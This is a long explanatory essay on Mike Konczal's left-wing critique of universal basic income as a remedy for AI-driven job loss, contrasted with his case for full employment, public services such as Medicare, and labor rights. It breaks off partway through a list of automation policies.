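# Mike Konczal's criticisms of universal basic income as an answer to automation

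## The automation argument for basic income, and who Mike Konczal is

Mike Konczal is an American writer on economic policy who has questioned universal basic income (UBI) from the political left. A UBI is a regular cash payment from the government to everyone, with no income test or work requirement. People have defended the idea on many grounds, but one argument has become common in the technology industry, which is that machines, now including AI, will leave many people without paid work, and those people will need an income. Konczal has put more weight on full employment, public services and labor rights. But he does not oppose UBI outright. In 2013 he stressed the benefits of a basic income, and in 2021 he called giving people incomes "fantastic".

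### What a basic income is

Three other policies often come up in the same debates. A negative income tax pays people whose earnings fall below a set level, and the payment shrinks as they earn more. A child allowance pays parents a regular sum for each child. A job guarantee offers a paid public job to anyone who wants one.

The negative income tax is the nearest relative of a UBI. Suppose it guarantees $12,000 a year and the payment falls by 50 cents for every dollar a person earns. Someone with no earnings gets $12,000, someone who earns $10,000 gets $7,000, and someone who earns $24,000 gets nothing. A UBI of $12,000 with an extra 50 percent tax on earnings would leave all three people with the same amount of money. But the government would pay out more, because a UBI goes to everyone and much of it comes back as tax. A UBI's gross cost, the sum of all payments, is therefore far higher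 than its net cost, which subtracts the extra tax that recipients pay to fund it. Mass unemployment would narrow the gap in gross cost between the two policies, because a negative income tax costs more as more people lose their earnings, while the gross cost of a UBI stays the same.

The United States has never adopted a national UBI. According to The New Republic's *The Left-Wing Policy That AI Evangelists Suddenly Love* (July 2025), it has had only experiments, which pay selected groups of people, usually no more than about $1,000 a month. American campaigners tend to call these schemes "guaranteed income", a broader term than UBI because it also covers payments made only to poor households.

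### The automation argument

Its advocates rarely set the argument out in full. Written as steps, it runs roughly like this:

1. Machines become able to do most of the work that people now do for pay, and do it more cheaply.
2. Employers buy machines instead of hiring, new kinds of jobs do not appear fast enough, and wages stop reaching most people.
3. Output keeps growing, so society as a whole is richer, but the income goes to whoever owns the machines.
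4. The state should therefore tax some of that income and pay everyone a regular sum.

The claims about machines, wages and output are forecasts, and a reader can accept one and doubt another. Tawil, in an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reduces the dispute over AI and jobs to two questions: when will AI reliably complete many work tasks, and how strong are the forces that create new jobs? Someone may expect very capable AI within a few years and still think people will find other work. Serious opinion varies widely. A policy paper from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, describes scenarios ranging from modest productivity growth to an economy in which output doubles and wages collapse.

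The forecasts do not settle whether to adopt a universal payment, which is a policy choice. Korinek (2022), a Brookings Institution working paper on a future in which labor loses most of its value, presents the scholarly version of the argument. He writes that if wages fall a great deal, avoiding mass misery will require distributing income by some means other than the labor market. But he names two ways to do this, either through benefits or by spreading ownership of capital widely enough that most people can live partly on its returns. A UBI is a form of the first. He also does not think that the end of wages must mean the end of work, since people could keep working for structure, purpose or meaning.

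Others start from the same forecast but ask for jobs instead of a basic income. In May 2026, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, posted an op-ed from The American Prospect on his House website. The op-ed, *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026), warns of unemployment on the scale of the Great Depression and proposes a mass employment program funded by a tax on AI. That program could replace the last step of the argument without changing the first three.

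Policy also matters earlier than the numbered list suggests, because how many workers employers replace depends partly on what governments reward. Research by Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo found that the US tax code favors spending on robots and software over spending on labor, which may push automation further than it would otherwise go. In *Beyond Redistribution*, Liu uses this point to criticize the argument's best-known advocates, technology executives who offer a UBI as the remedy for job losses. Liu says they treat those losses as inevitable, when the losses depend on who holds power over technology and markets. This criticism seems right, but it is weaker against someone who accepts that policy can slow the replacement of workers and doubts that it can slow it enough.

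Even if society grows richer, its citizens will receive a basic income only if a legislature votes for the tax and the payment. That vote may come at a time when the owners of the machines have more money and influence than ever. This is the New Republic article's main criticism of the AI industry's enthusiasm for UBI.

### Who has made the argument

The worry about automation is much older than AI. John Maynard Keynes wrote of "technological unemployment" in the 1930s and saw it as a chance to move from work toward leisure. In Project Syndicate's *Playing by the Rules*, the economic historian Robert Skidelsky joined the economist Paul Krugman in backing a guaranteed basic income, arguing that machines were by then displacing skilled as well as unskilled workers. The World Economic Forum's *We should let the robots take our jobs* (2017) cited an estimate by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers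 that automation would endanger 38 percent of US jobs by 2030, and proposed taxing the profits of companies that automate to fund a UBI.

Andrew Yang, an entrepreneur, brought the argument into a national election when he sought the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination. He promised $1,000 a month to every American adult and gave the loss of jobs to automation as the main reason. That $12,000 a year would provide a minimum income, but it would not replace most people's wages, as it would have to if the wage forecast is correct. Yang still defended the forecast in February 2026, when he and the economist Simon Johnson argued yes in Open to Debate's *Will AI Make Work Obsolete?* (2026). Chris Hughes, one of their two opponents, supports cash payments without accepting the forecast. He co-founded Facebook and chairs the Economic Security Project, an organization known for promoting cash payments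 and, since 2025, Konczal's employer.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, announced in a 2016 blog post that he would help fund a study of basic income. He wrote that he was "fairly confident" that some version of basic income would arrive at a national scale as technology eliminated traditional jobs and created great wealth. The study ran in Illinois and Texas and ended in 2024. By 2026 his main proposal concerned ownership instead. ABC News' *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking...* (2026) reports that he met Senator Bernie Sanders to discuss public ownership in AI companies. In July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had offered the US government 5 percent of its shares. Gooya News' Persian-language account of that report, *دنیای بدون شغل؟* ("A world without jobs?", 2026), adds that Altman wanted Anthropic, Google and Meta to give up the same share,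 and that he had earlier proposed a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and distribute the profits to ordinary Americans. The model is Alaska, which pays its residents a yearly dividend from oil money.

Like a UBI, a dividend of this kind gives everyone a check. But the amount depends on profits, which may be large or nothing, while a UBI is a fixed sum that the government owes. OpenAI's 5 percent was worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March 2026 valuation. Divided among some 340 million US residents, that is about $125 each, once, and only if the government sold the whole stake. Shares in Google and Meta would raise the figure, but it would still be far below $1,000 a month. Sanders called for a one-time 50 percent tax on the shares of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and regarded Altman's offer as a diluted version of public ownership. President Trump confirmed the talks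 but did not say they had produced a deal. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported bipartisan support in 2026 for a sovereign wealth fund that AI companies would pay for.

Altman may also have softened the forecast itself. *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (Ma, 2026) quotes David Sacks, until recently the White House's lead adviser on AI, as saying that Altman and Dario Amodei of Anthropic "have begun to walk back their claims of massive job loss". Sacks is not a neutral source, since he opposes public stakes in AI companies. *Sam Altman voices fears...* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Altman's public concern in late August 2026 was the concentration of power.

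Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, has made the boldest promise with the fewest details. He has predicted that nobody will need a job once AI can do everything, and that people will then have a "universal high income" instead of a basic one. At the VivaTech conference in Paris in 2024, he put the chance of this good outcome at around 80 percent and said that goods and services would be plentiful but people would have difficulty finding meaning in life. English Plus Podcast's *Universal High Income Sounds Wonderful Until You Ask Who Signs the Check* notes that Musk did not explain how the two kinds of income differ when he introduced the phrase. "Universal high income" describes a result without specifying a tax, fund or payment schedule, so a critic of UBI has little to assess.

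Amodei has contributed more to the forecast of job losses than to proposals for addressing them. In May 2025 he warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, according to *America Isn’t Ready For What AI Will Do To Jobs*, an Atlantic article reposted by Kritik Bakis. *What is really happening to jobs?*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, gives his unemployment figure as 20 percent and contrasts it with measured effects, which were still small. He has been cautious on policy. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he mentioned a large UBI but suspected that it would be only a small part of a solution. His company has since floated a "digital dividend" funded by taxes on the AI sector. Its policy paper says that AI may become a general substitute for human labor, in which case the central challenge would be to share the gains widely.

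### Mike Konczal

Konczal came to economic policy from finance. He grew up in Chicago, studied mathematics and computer science, took a master's degree in finance at the University of Illinois and worked as a financial engineer, according to the author biographies that Oak Lawn Library Friends' *Mike Konczal* and Podchaser reproduce. He then became known for his blog on the financial crisis, Rortybomb, and joined the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, after the Great Recession. He stayed for 14 years and eventually directed its work on macroeconomics, in which full employment was a central subject. Roosevelt Forward's *Mike Konczal* repeats a *New York Times Magazine* line that he had "a cult following among progressives".

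Most of his writing from those years is for a general audience. He was an economics columnist for *The Nation* and a contributing editor at *Dissent*, and his articles also appeared in the *Washington Post* and *Vox*. He wrote *Rewriting the Rules of the American Economy* (2015) with the economist Joseph Stiglitz, and *Freedom from the Market* (2021) on his own. The columns listed on The Nation's *Mike Konczal* page are often about employment and social insurance, the public programs that pay people when they are unemployed, old, disabled or ill. In a 2020 column, he calls unemployment insurance a vital part of economic freedom.

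In March 2024 Konczal joined the National Economic Council, the White House council that coordinates economic policy, as special assistant to the president for economic policy (Roosevelt Institute, *Mike Konczal to Join the National Economic Council*, 2024). In February 2025, after the Biden administration ended, he became senior director of policy and research at the Economic Security Project.

There is little evidence that the move reflects a conversion to guaranteed income, though that is one of the four areas of work the organization lists. In the Bluesky post announcing his new job, Konczal named as the essentials "fighting economic insecurity and corporate abuse, building social insurance and competitive markets". His main publication there so far, written with Becky Chao, is Economic Security Project's *The Affordability Framework* (2025), which traces the high cost of living to both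 "broken markets" and "broken incomes". In May 2026 he testified before a House oversight subcommittee, and the organization filed the testimony under affordability and markets.

The case for cash made by his employer, Economic Security Project, also differs from Altman's or Musk's. Its president, Natalie Foster, compares an income floor to a trampoline, from which people jump back up. The organization's *Ideas for Shared Economic Prosperity in the AI Transition* (2026) recommends considering an income floor for workers displaced by AI, alongside better unemployment insurance and public health care, and warns against using cash to justify the displacement. The brief names no individual author, and Konczal's views may differ from it.

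His main statements on basic income are these:

- 2013: a column
- 2021: *Freedom from the Market*
- 2021: an interview

Konczal has made no known statement on basic income as an answer to AI. His Bluesky posts from September to November 2025 are about the Federal Reserve, housing law, immigration raids and the demolition of part of the White House. He mentions AI once, asking why nobody has brought Dynare, a program for macroeconomic models, to Python now that code can be translated automatically. These posts cover only a few months, and he also writes a newsletter and gives interviews, so he may well have addressed the question elsewhere. His statements on basic income listed above all came before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so using them against the proposals of 2026 extends his argument to a case he had not yet seen.

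## What Konczal has said against basic income, and for it

Konczal's column "Thinking Utopian: How about a universal basic income?" ran on the *Washington Post*'s Wonkblog on May 11, 2013. BIEN, an international basic income network, listed four replies published within two days. According to its summary, Konczal covered arguments that attract both left and right to the idea and arguments that put them off. In *Curious Utopias*, the socialist writer Peter Frase (2013) read the column as mostly about the left's objections, though Konczal ended by emphasizing the benefits.

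### The left's objections

One objection concerns gender equality. Konczal linked to a post by the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, who argued that in the short term a basic income would clearly help only women who would stay out of paid work anyway. She thought the effects on other women's income and working hours were hard to predict. She also doubted that the payment would make society value care more, since a school dropout who watches videos all day would get the same sum as a full-time carer. She warned of a "child care trap" in the Netherlands, where a full-time place cost over 1,000 euros a month. If a basic income came with a flat tax and the end of child care subsidies, many mothers could not afford to work.

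Matt Bruenig answered Robeyns the same day in *The weak feminist case against a basic income* (2013). He said the worry about working hours applies only to women who live with men, because it is about which partner cuts back when the household gets a check. He calculated from survey data that about 72 percent of adult American women had no spouse, were outside the labor force, or both. That figure overstates his case, since a woman without a spouse may still live with a man. He argued more convincingly that carers who now receive nothing would receive $10,000, whatever society thought of them.

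Konczal wrote that he knew of no child care subsidies in the United States, but there are some. *Universal Basic Income May Sound Attractive*, from the think tank Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, lists child care assistance among the programs that the right's version of a UBI would abolish. American mothers could therefore fall into Robeyns's trap too. Frase, who is sympathetic to basic income, accepts part of the wider worry, noting that more "voluntary" work often means more unpaid work for women.

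In the column, Konczal also considered how a UBI would relate to the existing welfare state. He cited the economist Barbara Bergmann, who wanted child care, health care and education to come first because a developed welfare state "guarantees that certain specific human needs will be met". Cash does not guarantee this, since a parent with an extra $12,000 may still find no affordable child care nearby. Bergmann's argument for putting services first matters only if a country cannot afford both services and a basic income. Robeyns thought this likely, and feared that a sizeable basic income would leave no public money for schools or health care. Bruenig replied that funding services as well is "just a matter of budgeting it out", but this assumes that a country can afford both, which is the point in dispute. He preferred a "social wage", a basic income plus supplements for children, disability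 and old age, which would cost more than a plain UBI of the same size.

Frase mentions the remaining objection, about democracy at work, only in a phrase. An independent income makes it easier for a worker to leave a bad employer, but it doesn't give them a say in how the firm operates. Frase himself cites the sociologist Göran Therborn, who called basic income a "curious utopia of resignation", a response to welfare cuts and to fading hopes of workers' control.

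Konczal described the benefits of a basic income in a later column for The Nation, *These Policies Could Move America Toward a Universal Basic Income*. He wrote that a check of about $12,000 a year per person would eliminate poverty, and that the government could arrange it fairly easily through the tax code, without a "large, stigmatizing welfare apparatus".

### How utopian is it?

Konczal doubted that the United States would adopt a basic income soon, but thought it worth "taking a moment to think Utopian". In *Is a Universal Basic Income Really Utopian?* (Common Dreams, 2013), a repost of his second reply, Bruenig called the column "wonderful" but disputed the word "Utopian", which he thought Konczal had borrowed from a book by the sociologist Erik Olin Wright. Bruenig agreed that a UBI had no political prospects at the time, but argued that it was not utopian in the ordinary sense of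 an unprecedented new society. It would leave private property and capitalist markets as they are, and the government already collects taxes and pays benefits.

Bruenig also cited precedents in rural India and Namibia, though these were local experiments. He called Social Security, the American public pension, "more or less a UBI for old people" and credited it with cutting poverty among the elderly from 35 to 10 percent in the 35 years after 1960. That drop supports the case for cash, but Social Security goes to people with a substantial work record, as CBPP points out, so it is a poor precedent for paying people who have never worked.

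This reply does little to weaken Konczal's argument, since his main point was that a UBI was politically unlikely. It may even support the left-wing critics he cited. If a UBI leaves capitalist markets intact, as Bruenig says to reassure his readers, someone who objects to how people are treated in those markets has less reason to want one.

Frase addressed that problem directly. According to the subtitle of the version of his essay in Jacobin's *Curious Utopias* (2013), a UBI "may not be much of a utopia in itself" but points in "surprisingly radical directions". He borrowed the French writer André Gorz's idea of a "non-reformist reform", a change that a country can make under capitalism and that shifts power toward workers, so that further changes become possible. To explain how a UBI could do this, he drew on "A Capitalist Road to Communism", a 1986 essay by Robert van der Veen and Philippe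 Van Parijs.

Suppose the grant covers everyone's basic needs and the economy can sustain it. Nobody has to take an unpleasant job to survive, so employers must pay more to fill those jobs. Pay for enjoyable work falls, because people can afford to do it for little. Employers then automate the unpleasant jobs because they have become expensive. As paid work shrinks, the tax base and the grant shrink too, but people need less money because machines and volunteers supply more of what they want for free.

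In this story a basic income causes automation, whereas the technology industry presents basic income as the remedy for automation. Frase did not offer the story as a forecast, and he said it leaves out the resistance of owners who would lose profits and power, and the ecological limits on abundance. The story gives Konczal's readers a reason to think that cash could strengthen workers in the long run. It does not answer Bergmann's argument, because a person who needs surgery next month needs a hospital, and a grant too small to live on would never start the process.

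In the August 2016 *Nation* column, Konczal said the debate stalls because a basic income challenges how people think about work and money. To get around this political obstacle, he proposed three more modest first steps, which BIEN (2016) summarizes: a child allowance of $2,500 a year per child, a minimum wage of at least $12 an hour, and guaranteed paid leave. BIEN complained that none would give unconditional cash to all Americans, and suggested a dividend from a carbon or land tax. The complaint is fair, since only the child allowance resembles a basic income and the other two help people who have jobs. Still, Konczal presented all three as moves toward a UBI, which is odd for an opponent.

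### Cash in place of programs

Konczal had been much harsher two years earlier about one version of basic income. In August 2014, the philosopher Matt Zwolinski made a "pragmatic libertarian case" for a basic income in the online journal Cato Unbound. Zwolinski described a federal welfare system of at least 126 programs that cost more than $668 billion a year, and argued for replacing it with something simpler.

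Konczal replied that Zwolinski had misdescribed the system. As quoted in Equitable Growth's *Morning Must-Read* (2014), he pointed out that Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, took $228 billion and six other big programs took $212 billion, which together is two-thirds of the money. Many of the other 119 programs are small grants, largely to nonprofits, such as $2.5 billion to help with adoptions or $10 million for clinics that help poor people with their taxes, so a long list of them is poor evidence that bureaucrats dominate anyone's life. Josh Martin, who summarized the post for BIEN, adds that Konczal put average administrative costs at around 5 percent. If that rate held for the whole budget, eliminating every administrator would save about $33 billion, or roughly $100 a year for each American.

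This is an effective answer to the claim that a UBI could pay for itself by cutting waste. Konczal aimed it only at the libertarian argument, and it doesn't apply to proposals to fund a UBI with new taxes.

### Market dependency

By 2021 Konczal had a more general way to tell good versions of basic income from bad ones. His book *Freedom from the Market* is about what he calls market dependency, which means having to buy necessities that markets supply badly. He used basic income as an example in *Life Beyond Markets, with Mike Konczal*, Tim Barker's interview with him about the book for *Dissent*. He said that people on the left who are nervous about basic income think it will create more market dependency, and that many of its advocates have wanted exactly that. He named Milton Friedman and Charles Murray, who he said are "explicit" that a basic income would make it possible to get rid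 of Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans.

The record supports Konczal on Murray, a political scientist at the American Enterprise Institute. Frase, in *On the Politics of Basic Income*, quotes Murray's list of programs to abolish, which includes Medicare, Medicaid, Social Security and food stamps. The record is less clear on Friedman. He offered his negative income tax as an alternative to the postwar welfare state, which New Statesman (2023) describes as trying to meet needs such as food and shelter through central planning, often outside the market. But he published the proposal in *Capitalism and Freedom* in 1962, three years before Congress created Medicare, so any explicit remark about ending the program must come from elsewhere.

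Murray's plan is detailed enough to judge by Konczal's test. According to a Brookings memo (2019), the plan would pay $13,000 a year to every American aged 21 or over, falling to $6,500 for people who earn $50,000 or more, and each person would have to spend $3,000 on health insurance.

A woman of 70 with heart disease and no earnings now has Medicare, which covers much of her treatment, and a Social Security pension. Under Murray's plan she loses both and receives $13,000. She has to find an insurer and spend the required $3,000 on coverage, which leaves $10,000 for everything else, including any treatment her policy doesn't cover. Markets supply health insurance badly because insurers make more money by avoiding sick customers. A law could force insurers to charge everyone the same price, but the plan would still fail because it increases her market dependency, leaving her to rely on a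 private company for something the government now guarantees.

Murray would say that existing programs work badly and that people spend money better than agencies do. That may be true of food or clothes, but it is much less convincing for insurance, where sellers least want the customers who most need coverage.

A different plan would keep Medicare and the other public services and add cash for children, people who care for relatives, the old and the disabled. Most people in these groups either cannot earn a living from a job or do work that no employer pays for. In the same interview, Konczal said that such people need an income, and that providing incomes is "fantastic, because capitalism will not do that for most people". The woman of 70 would keep her Medicare and have more money. A man who has left his job to look after a disabled son would no longer need a wage to buy food. This plan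 passes because nobody would have to buy anything that the government used to provide.

The two verdicts follow from reasons Konczal gives in the book. Matt Mazewski's Commonweal review lists five, including that markets distribute even essential goods by ability to pay, that the state supplies some services more efficiently, and that markets don't reward unpaid care. The lack of reward for care is a reason to give people cash, while the efficiency of public health insurance is a reason to keep providing it as a service.

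But the plan that passes is not a UBI, since a healthy 30-year-old without children gets nothing from it. A fairer test of UBI would use a plan that also gives that 30-year-old $12,000, leaves every public service in place and raises the money through taxes on high incomes. This plan passes too, because she doesn't have to buy anything she didn't buy before, and she depends less on whichever employer will hire her. If she already had to buy health insurance, she still does, so the plan improves her position without removing the dependency. Konczal's argument therefore counts against paying for a UBI by abolishing services, not against UBI itself. His remark that the test applies to "various forms of basic income" suggests that he saw it this way.

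However, Konczal gives no rule for weighing one kind of dependency against another. Murray's plan would also give $13,000 to a healthy young worker who now receives almost nothing from the government, so she would depend less on her employer, while the woman of 70 would depend more on insurers. The loss of Medicare seems serious enough to decide against Murray's plan, but a plan that cut a minor service to fund a large payment would be much harder to judge.

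### Does cash itself concede too much?

Historian Anton Jäger and sociologist Daniel Zamora Vargas, who wrote *Welfare for Markets* (2023), object to UBI as such. Daniel Steinmetz-Jenkins interviewed them about the book in *Why These Leftists Oppose Free Money*. Jäger treats UBI as a cash transfer and contrasts such transfers with free or cheap public services such as health care, transit and schools. He argues that these services remove part of life from the market, while cash helps people participate in it. He accepts that left-wing and right-wing proposals differ, but says that all of them concede more to the market than the older approach did. Zamora also sees a loss for democracy, because citizens have to decide together what people need when a government provides a service, whereas a check leaves that decision to each person.

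Konczal shares some of Jäger and Zamora's suspicion. He recalled that when he began work on his book, people were asking whether to "just replace everything with cash". But he also told Barker that he would not necessarily call the book anti-market, because it is about using markets in the right places. If grocery stores supply food well, giving people money for groceries is a sensible policy and gives up nothing important. A UBI added to a full set of public services passes Konczal's test, but Jäger and Zamora would still regard it as the wrong direction for the left.

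Konczal has the stronger argument here. A public pension is also cash that people spend in shops, and it has freed millions of old people from having to sell their labor. Jäger himself says that a truly generous basic income would let workers retreat from the labor market and increase their bargaining power. He is more persuasive when he predicts that employers will never allow a payment that large, and will instead get small cash payments that replace services and open new markets to companies. Bunk's *Escape from the Market*, an extract from a review of Jäger and Zamora's book, draws the opposite lesson from the same history. The reviewer argues that if opponents have repeatedly defeated basic income because it threatens the incentive to work, it must be less friendly to the market than Jäger and Zamora think.

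### Cost, feasibility and robots

Two common objections to UBI, that it costs too much and that no legislature would pass it, come more from others than from Konczal. CBPP sets out both at length, including the argument that a UBI could pass only with conservative votes and on terms that would increase poverty. It credits Konczal with a narrower point from his 2014 post, that abolishing Medicaid, food stamps and similar programs would still not raise enough for a meaningful UBI. He wrote in 2013 that the United States was unlikely to adopt a UBI soon, but he treated this as a reason to imagine more boldly and later to propose first steps.

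His doubts about the premise that robots will replace workers, by contrast, are his own. He set them out in *The Hard Work of Taking Apart Post-Work Fantasy* (Roosevelt Institute, 2015), a response to an *Atlantic* cover story about a world without work. The post never mentions basic income, so applying it to the automation argument requires a small inference.

Konczal began by arguing that a writer in the 1850s could have been right to predict that agriculture would shrink from 70 to 20 percent of the workforce within a century, but wrong to predict the end of work. The comparison is weaker than it looks because farm workers moved into jobs that the new machines could not do, and people who expect very capable AI doubt that enough such jobs will remain.

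His argument about the transition does not depend on that comparison. He supposed that Americans' total working hours had already peaked and would fall by 4 percent a year, to about a quarter of the old level after 34 years, a scenario he considered wildly aggressive. Even so, Americans would work around 2 billion more years during the decline, and their pay and conditions would matter throughout. He complained that liberal organizations were already using the coming of robots as an excuse to neglect low wages. He also doubted that employers would build the robots at all while labor stayed cheap, which is close to the mechanism in Frase's story.

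He then asked what would happen if the forecast came true. Writers on the end of work tend to assume that a richer society will share its wealth. Konczal expected the value of capital to soar while few people owned it, and thought this could produce politics "more favorable to fascism than to robust egalitarianism". This is his most serious challenge to the automation argument, because it accepts the forecast but disputes the last step, in which the state taxes the owners and pays everyone else. Ten years later, *The New Republic* made a similar point about the AI industry's enthusiasm for UBI. Konczal wrote that "who owns the robots" would determine how everyone else spends their time. Proposals for public stakes in AI companies at least address that question, while a UBI leaves ownership unchanged and relies on the owners continuing to pay the tax.

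## Full employment, public services and labor rights as the alternative

Konczal has set out his alternative to UBI across columns, interviews and a book. Much of it depends on employers needing workers, and according to the automation argument, that need will mostly disappear.

### How full employment raises bargaining power

In March 2021, just after Congress passed a $1.9 trillion stimulus, Konczal set a target of 9.5 million new jobs in *Biden's Next Goal Should Be Full Employment*, an article in The Nation. That would only restore the labor market of late 2019, when unemployment was around 3.5 percent. Pay had risen steadily for low-wage workers, and employers had hired more people who had been in prison, although policymakers in both parties had assumed that unemployment couldn't stay so low without causing inflation. Konczal thought even that recovery was incomplete, because Black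 unemployment was still 6 percent.

Scarce labor gives workers power. If a restaurant pays a cook $14 an hour and ten people apply whenever the job is open, the owner can refuse a raise because the cook is easy to replace. If unemployment falls and nobody applies, the owner has to offer more money, training or predictable hours. The restaurant across the street is also short of applicants, so the cook can move there for $16. The first owner then has to pay the remaining staff more to keep them.

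Konczal described this process in January 2022, in The Nation's *The Revolution Against Low-Wage Work*. He pointed out that people were leaving for better jobs, not giving up on work as journalists' talk of a "Great Resignation" implied. The figures came from surveys of employers, which don't record where workers go next. Over two years, wages after inflation had risen by 5.1 percent for the lowest-paid quarter of workers and by 9.7 percent for younger workers. He credited policy for these gains, and his account of full employment includes cash support through stimulus checks and unemployment benefits as well as rapid job growth.

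Later research supports the main claim. Autor, Dube and McGrew (2023) compared US states and found that after the pandemic, low-paid workers' real wages grew faster where labor was scarcer. The gains were concentrated among workers who changed employers, and young workers without a college degree became more likely to quit over low pay. The Roosevelt Institute's *The Labor Leverage Ratio* (2022) reported that about three workers quit for every one discharged, the highest ratio on record.

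Konczal was less reliable on inflation. In October 2021, he wrote in The Nation's *Ignore the Naysayers. A Full-Employment Recovery Is Possible* that inflation was confined to a few sectors that the pandemic had disrupted. Inflation reached about 9 percent in mid-2022. By February 2023, according to The Nation's *Unemployment* page, he was arguing that a short period of inflation slightly above 2 percent would be worth it to keep the economy's gains.

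Inflation then fell without mass unemployment. *Too Many Economists Thought This Was Impossible*, a column in The Nation from autumn 2023, gives part of the credit to people who had joined the labor force. The employment rate of disabled people, for instance, had reached 23 percent, four points higher than in 2019. This fits the finding by Mason, Konczal and Melodia (2021) that disadvantaged groups depend more than others on a tight labor market. They also estimated that strong demand could raise the share of people with jobs to about 68 percent within a decade, or 28 million more jobs than the Congressional Budget Office projected. That estimate still looked very optimistic in autumn 2023, when only 62.8 percent were working or looking for work.

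Countries can also have good jobs without very low unemployment. A Boston Review comparison of twenty rich democracies from 1979 to 2007 found that some had decent pay and low poverty even though their unemployment seldom or never fell below 4 percent. Very low unemployment is also easy to lose, since a recession takes away workers' other job offers within months. Konczal said in a June 2021 interview that workers' gains would last only if they turned their momentary individual advantages into collective bargaining power (Bluhm 2021).

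### Labor rights and hours

The Wagner Act of 1935 gave most private-sector workers the right to form unions and required employers to bargain with them. Konczal told Barker that the New Deal had tentatively brought some democracy into the workplace. A cook with a union can help change how a badly run kitchen works instead of quitting. A basic income may help strikers hold out, but it doesn't oblige their employer to negotiate.

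Konczal treats the eight-hour day as another limit on what employers can demand. A worker who refuses a ten-hour day on their own will probably lose the job to someone who accepts the hours, so shorter hours usually require a law or a union. Workers won such laws in the early twentieth century, and a conservative Supreme Court overturned some of them. A large enough UBI would let some people choose part-time work, but only if employers offered it.

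His demands for the present are more technical. In the January 2022 column, he backed the PRO Act, a bill to strengthen the right to organize, and a ban on noncompete clauses, which stop workers from taking a job with a rival firm. The ban also supports full employment, because a cook whose contract forbids working at the restaurant across the street cannot accept a job offer from it.

Konczal told Barker that the old ideal of a "family wage", enough for one earner to support a household, pushes people into a family structure they may not want. Even that wage, he said, does not provide health care, retirement or children's education, and he wants the government to supply some of these directly.

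### Two public services and what cash could not have done

During the Second World War, American factories needed women workers, many of whom had young children. Congress quickly funded public day cares that any family could use for a small fee. Konczal told Barker that there was no income test because the military "wanted bombers" and had no interest in paying social workers to keep files on families.

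Men in Congress disliked the day care centers, conservatives thought they undermined the family, and the Catholic Church opposed them. Social workers wanted to get the case files back and limit the program to people they considered poor. After the war, women across the country campaigned to save the centers and kept them open nationally for one more year. California made its centers permanent but added a means test. In 1954 Congress created a tax deduction for child care. Only people who itemize can claim it, and most of the benefit goes to those who already have the most.

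Sending every mother a check in 1943 would not have created enough day care places, because workers and building materials were scarce. Mothers in a factory town would mostly have bid against one another for the few places available. This argument is weaker in peacetime, when parents with money to spend can attract new providers. But new providers may take years to open, and they have little reason to choose a poor or remote area if they can earn more elsewhere.

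Konczal's other case, about Medicare and racial segregation, appears in *When Medicare Helped Kill Jim Crow*, an article in The Nation adapted from his book. Many Southern hospitals were still segregated in 1965, a year after the Civil Rights Act banned discrimination by programs that received federal money. The federal government had helped build them under a 1946 law that allowed separate facilities of supposedly equal quality. Its grants had paid for segregated hospitals in 65 of Alabama's 67 counties.

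Medicare was due to start in July 1966, and hospitals needed its money. Federal officials required each hospital to desegregate fully before it could receive any. Their inspectors relied on Black employees to tell them about things like hidden, segregated break rooms. At one Texas hospital the administrator refused to cooperate, and the inspector, Richard Smith, replied that his refusal had just cost the hospital $100 million in Medicare funding. A week later the chairman of the board called to say that the hospital had fired the administrator and to ask what else it had to do. The share of the country's hospitals that met the requirements rose from half in April to more than 99 percent by July 21.

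If the government had instead given everyone over 65 enough money to pay for treatment, Selma Baptist Hospital in Alabama, which accepted no Black patients, could still have refused a Black patient who had the full price of an operation. The hospital could afford to lose that patient's money but not Medicare's, because the government was paying for nearly all elderly patients and could attach a condition to the payments.

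The condition also helped people whom Medicare did not cover. Before desegregation, about 40 of every 1,000 Black infants died, and the rate fell by nearly half within a decade. Konczal attributes this drop to hospital desegregation, although Medicaid began in the same period and may explain some of it. *The Politics of Racial Disparities*, a study of Jackson, Mississippi, also found that hospitals desegregated mainly because of the threat of losing federal money, but that many of the changes were cosmetic.

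The government had power over these hospitals because it paid them directly, even though most stayed in private or local hands. The case therefore supports direct public payment, which is narrower than government-run health care. A UBI doesn't give the government this power because each household decides where its money goes. But a country that has Medicare can add a UBI without losing its power over hospitals.

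### The cash he does support

Konczal's best-developed case for cash is his defense of unemployment insurance. In *Unemployment Insurance Is a Vital Part of Economic Freedom*, published in The Nation in May 2020, he defended the pandemic expansion, which added $600 a week to each person's benefit and covered gig workers and contractors for the first time. For the lowest-paid workers, the total matched or exceeded their old wages. He argued that this would force employers to raise pay and improve conditions, since workers had another option. He also complained that policy debate had moved on to UBI and free public services and forgotten unemployment insurance.

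Critics said the extra benefits would keep people from looking for work, and in 2021 several Republican-controlled states ended them ahead of schedule. In his October column, Konczal cited research finding that the cuts increased hardship but did not increase job growth. This is good evidence about temporary benefits during a fast recovery, but weaker evidence about a payment that people expect to receive for life.

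Konczal would prefer a federal unemployment insurance system to the present one, in which each state sets its own rules. He told Barker that the program's designers in the 1930s knew a federal system would be better, but left the rules to the states because they expected the Supreme Court to strike down anything more ambitious. In 2020, many states struggled for weeks to pay the expanded benefits.

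The child allowance he supports is closer to a UBI. In December 2019 Senators Michael Bennet, a Democrat, and Mitt Romney, a Republican, proposed paying the child tax credit to families even if they had little or no income. The next month Konczal wrote in The Nation (*Finally, a Bipartisan Bill That Would Help All Families*) that the bill would in effect create "a basic income for all families with children". Like basic income advocates, he argued that a payment to everyone links the interests of poor and middle-class families, protects the program from attacks on welfare, and acts as a wage for unpaid care. He thought the bill's $1,500 a year for each child under 6 was too low. He hoped politicians could move on from there to family leave and universal day care.

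### Paul's program and Chao's brief

Konczal wrote none of this as a plan for AI. Mark Paul, an economist who was also at the Roosevelt Institute, did write about automation. Paul, in *Don’t Fear the Robots* (2018), proposes five policies:

- full employment
- shorter patents and copyrights
- public research that favors technology which helps workers instead of replacing them
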